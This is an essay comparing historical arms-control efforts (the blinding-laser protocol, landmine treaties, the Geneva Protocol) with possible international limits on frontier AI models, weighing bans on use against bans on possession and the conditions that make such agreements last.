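The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons. In January 1995 its delegate said the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and members of Congress campaigned against this position, and the Pentagon reversed it in September. In October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, adopted a protocol. *New Protocol on Blinding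 Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) calls it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they also have other functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment. They must take precautions against blinding people with these lasers, but blinding a soldier by accident does not break the ban.

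Ten states wanted to prohibit production too. Four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The supporters hoped to raise the issue again at a later conference, but more than 30 years later the protocol still does not ban production.

The ban on using and transferring blinding lasers may have been enough without a ban on having them. The United States cancelled its rifle laser during the negotiations, and Doswald-Beck reported signs that Norinco had withdrawn its product. A blinding laser has little value to an army that is not allowed to fire it or to a company that is not allowed to export it. The same ban would matter much less to the developer of a general-purpose model.

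### Landmines

The first modern rules on landmines also restricted only their use. A 1980 protocol to the same convention required armies to keep mines away from civilians, for instance by fencing or marking minefields. Many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

Campaigners then sought a complete ban, but only 14 states supported one when the parties met in 1995. In 1996 the parties reached consensus only on stricter rules that still allowed the mines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Members may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land (ICBL-CMC, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025).

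The Ottawa treaty is much stricter than the protocol, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Even so, by 2022 states had destroyed more than 53 million mines or removed them from their arsenals. The stigma against mines also influenced some states outside the treaty. In 2014 the United States promised to use such mines only on the Korean Peninsula.

Members found the Ottawa Treaty easiest to keep while they felt safe. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many governments in the 1990s thought they were giving up weapons they no longer needed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes these as the most exits from any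 humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine has announced it is suspending its obligations during the war, a step that Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls unlawful.

### The conditions for success

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts at arms control ranging from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They concluded that governments want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Whether the limit lasts depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply and check on one another, and how many of them must take part. They wrote about military uses of AI, but the same conditions can apply to frontier models.

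**Military value.** Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are far more useful. Frontier models are useful to armies and to almost every other part of an economy. *Artificial intelligence arms control*, from the newsletter longwalls, argues that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for both military and economic reasons. This usefulness makes frontier models much harder to ban than gas was. A disaster could change opinion, since people did not fully understand the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them.

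A rule of "no AI" would be hard to understand, unlike "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and use it for so many things. A computing threshold like the EU's would be clearer, but more efficient training would weaken it over time. Scharre and Lamberth advise governments that regulate a new technology to focus on what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details soon go out of date. That approach worked for lasers, but for frontier models it would lead back to banning purposes instead of capabilities.

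**Ability to comply.** Between the world wars, governments agreed that submarines should warn merchant ships before sinking them. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was an easy target, so the rule collapsed in wartime. A treaty that required AI developers to guarantee that their systems lack a dangerous ability could fail in the same way, because developers cannot yet guarantee this.

Inspectors would find it harder to detect a finished AI model than a chemical arsenal, which fills warehouses. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even if inspectors approve a system, its owner can change the software after they leave. They would have a better chance of catching a state that was training a forbidden model than one that was hiding a finished copy, because training the largest models requires many specialised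 chips and a great deal of electricity.

**The number of parties** is the most favourable condition, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The United States and the Soviet Union kept complicated missile agreements partly because only two governments had to agree. Those agreements became harder to sustain as other countries acquired missiles. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, citing North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China. An American–Chinese agreement on frontier AI would also become harder to sustain if developers elsewhere caught up.

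### Groundwork or substitute

Supporters of bans on use argue that such bans make further limits easier to agree on later. Zanders makes this case for the Geneva Protocol, which helped to make gas and germ warfare illegitimate and kept the subject on the diplomatic agenda. The Protocol's wording also helped to define the use of chemical weapons as a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. Scharre and Lamberth likewise find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. For example, the landmine treaty probably made it easier to ban cluster munitions in 2008.

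The opposing argument is that a ban on use lets governments satisfy public demand while giving up little, and that it displaces a stricter limit. In 1920 the League of Nations Council condemned poison gas partly because the press knew the Council was discussing the subject. Governments could still make gas. Jack Beard, a legal scholar cited in Wikipedia's *Geneva Protocol*, notes that the protocol left states free to research biological weapons. The blinding-laser protocol partly fits this argument too, since governments lost interest in banning production once they had banned use.

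A ban on use could have displaced a stricter ban only if governments had been willing to accept the stricter one. There is little sign that they were in 1925, when they could not even agree to stop exporting gas. In 1995, four governments opposed a ban on producing blinding laser weapons and could have blocked it under the consensus rule. The weak landmine rules of 1980 and 1996 had the opposite effect, because they disappointed campaigners and helped persuade them to seek a complete ban in another forum.

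A ban on using a weapon is neither sufficient nor necessary for a limit on possessing it. Governments banned expanding bullets from war in 1899, but police forces still buy them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles without first promising never to use them.

Nobody knows what governments would have done without the Geneva Protocol, so it is unclear whether the Protocol made the later conventions more likely. The conventions may have come about mainly because the weapons lost their value and inspection improved. Three cases in which a ban on use became a ban on possession are also too few to give a reliable probability for AI, especially as people remember successful treaties better than failed proposals.

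Even if bans on use lay the groundwork for bans on possession, the process may be too slow. If countries agreed in 2026 to limit the use of frontier AI, a ban on possessing it would follow in 2073 at the pace of the biological weapons ban. The landmine campaign began in 1991 and reached the Ottawa treaty in only six years, but it did so by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China.
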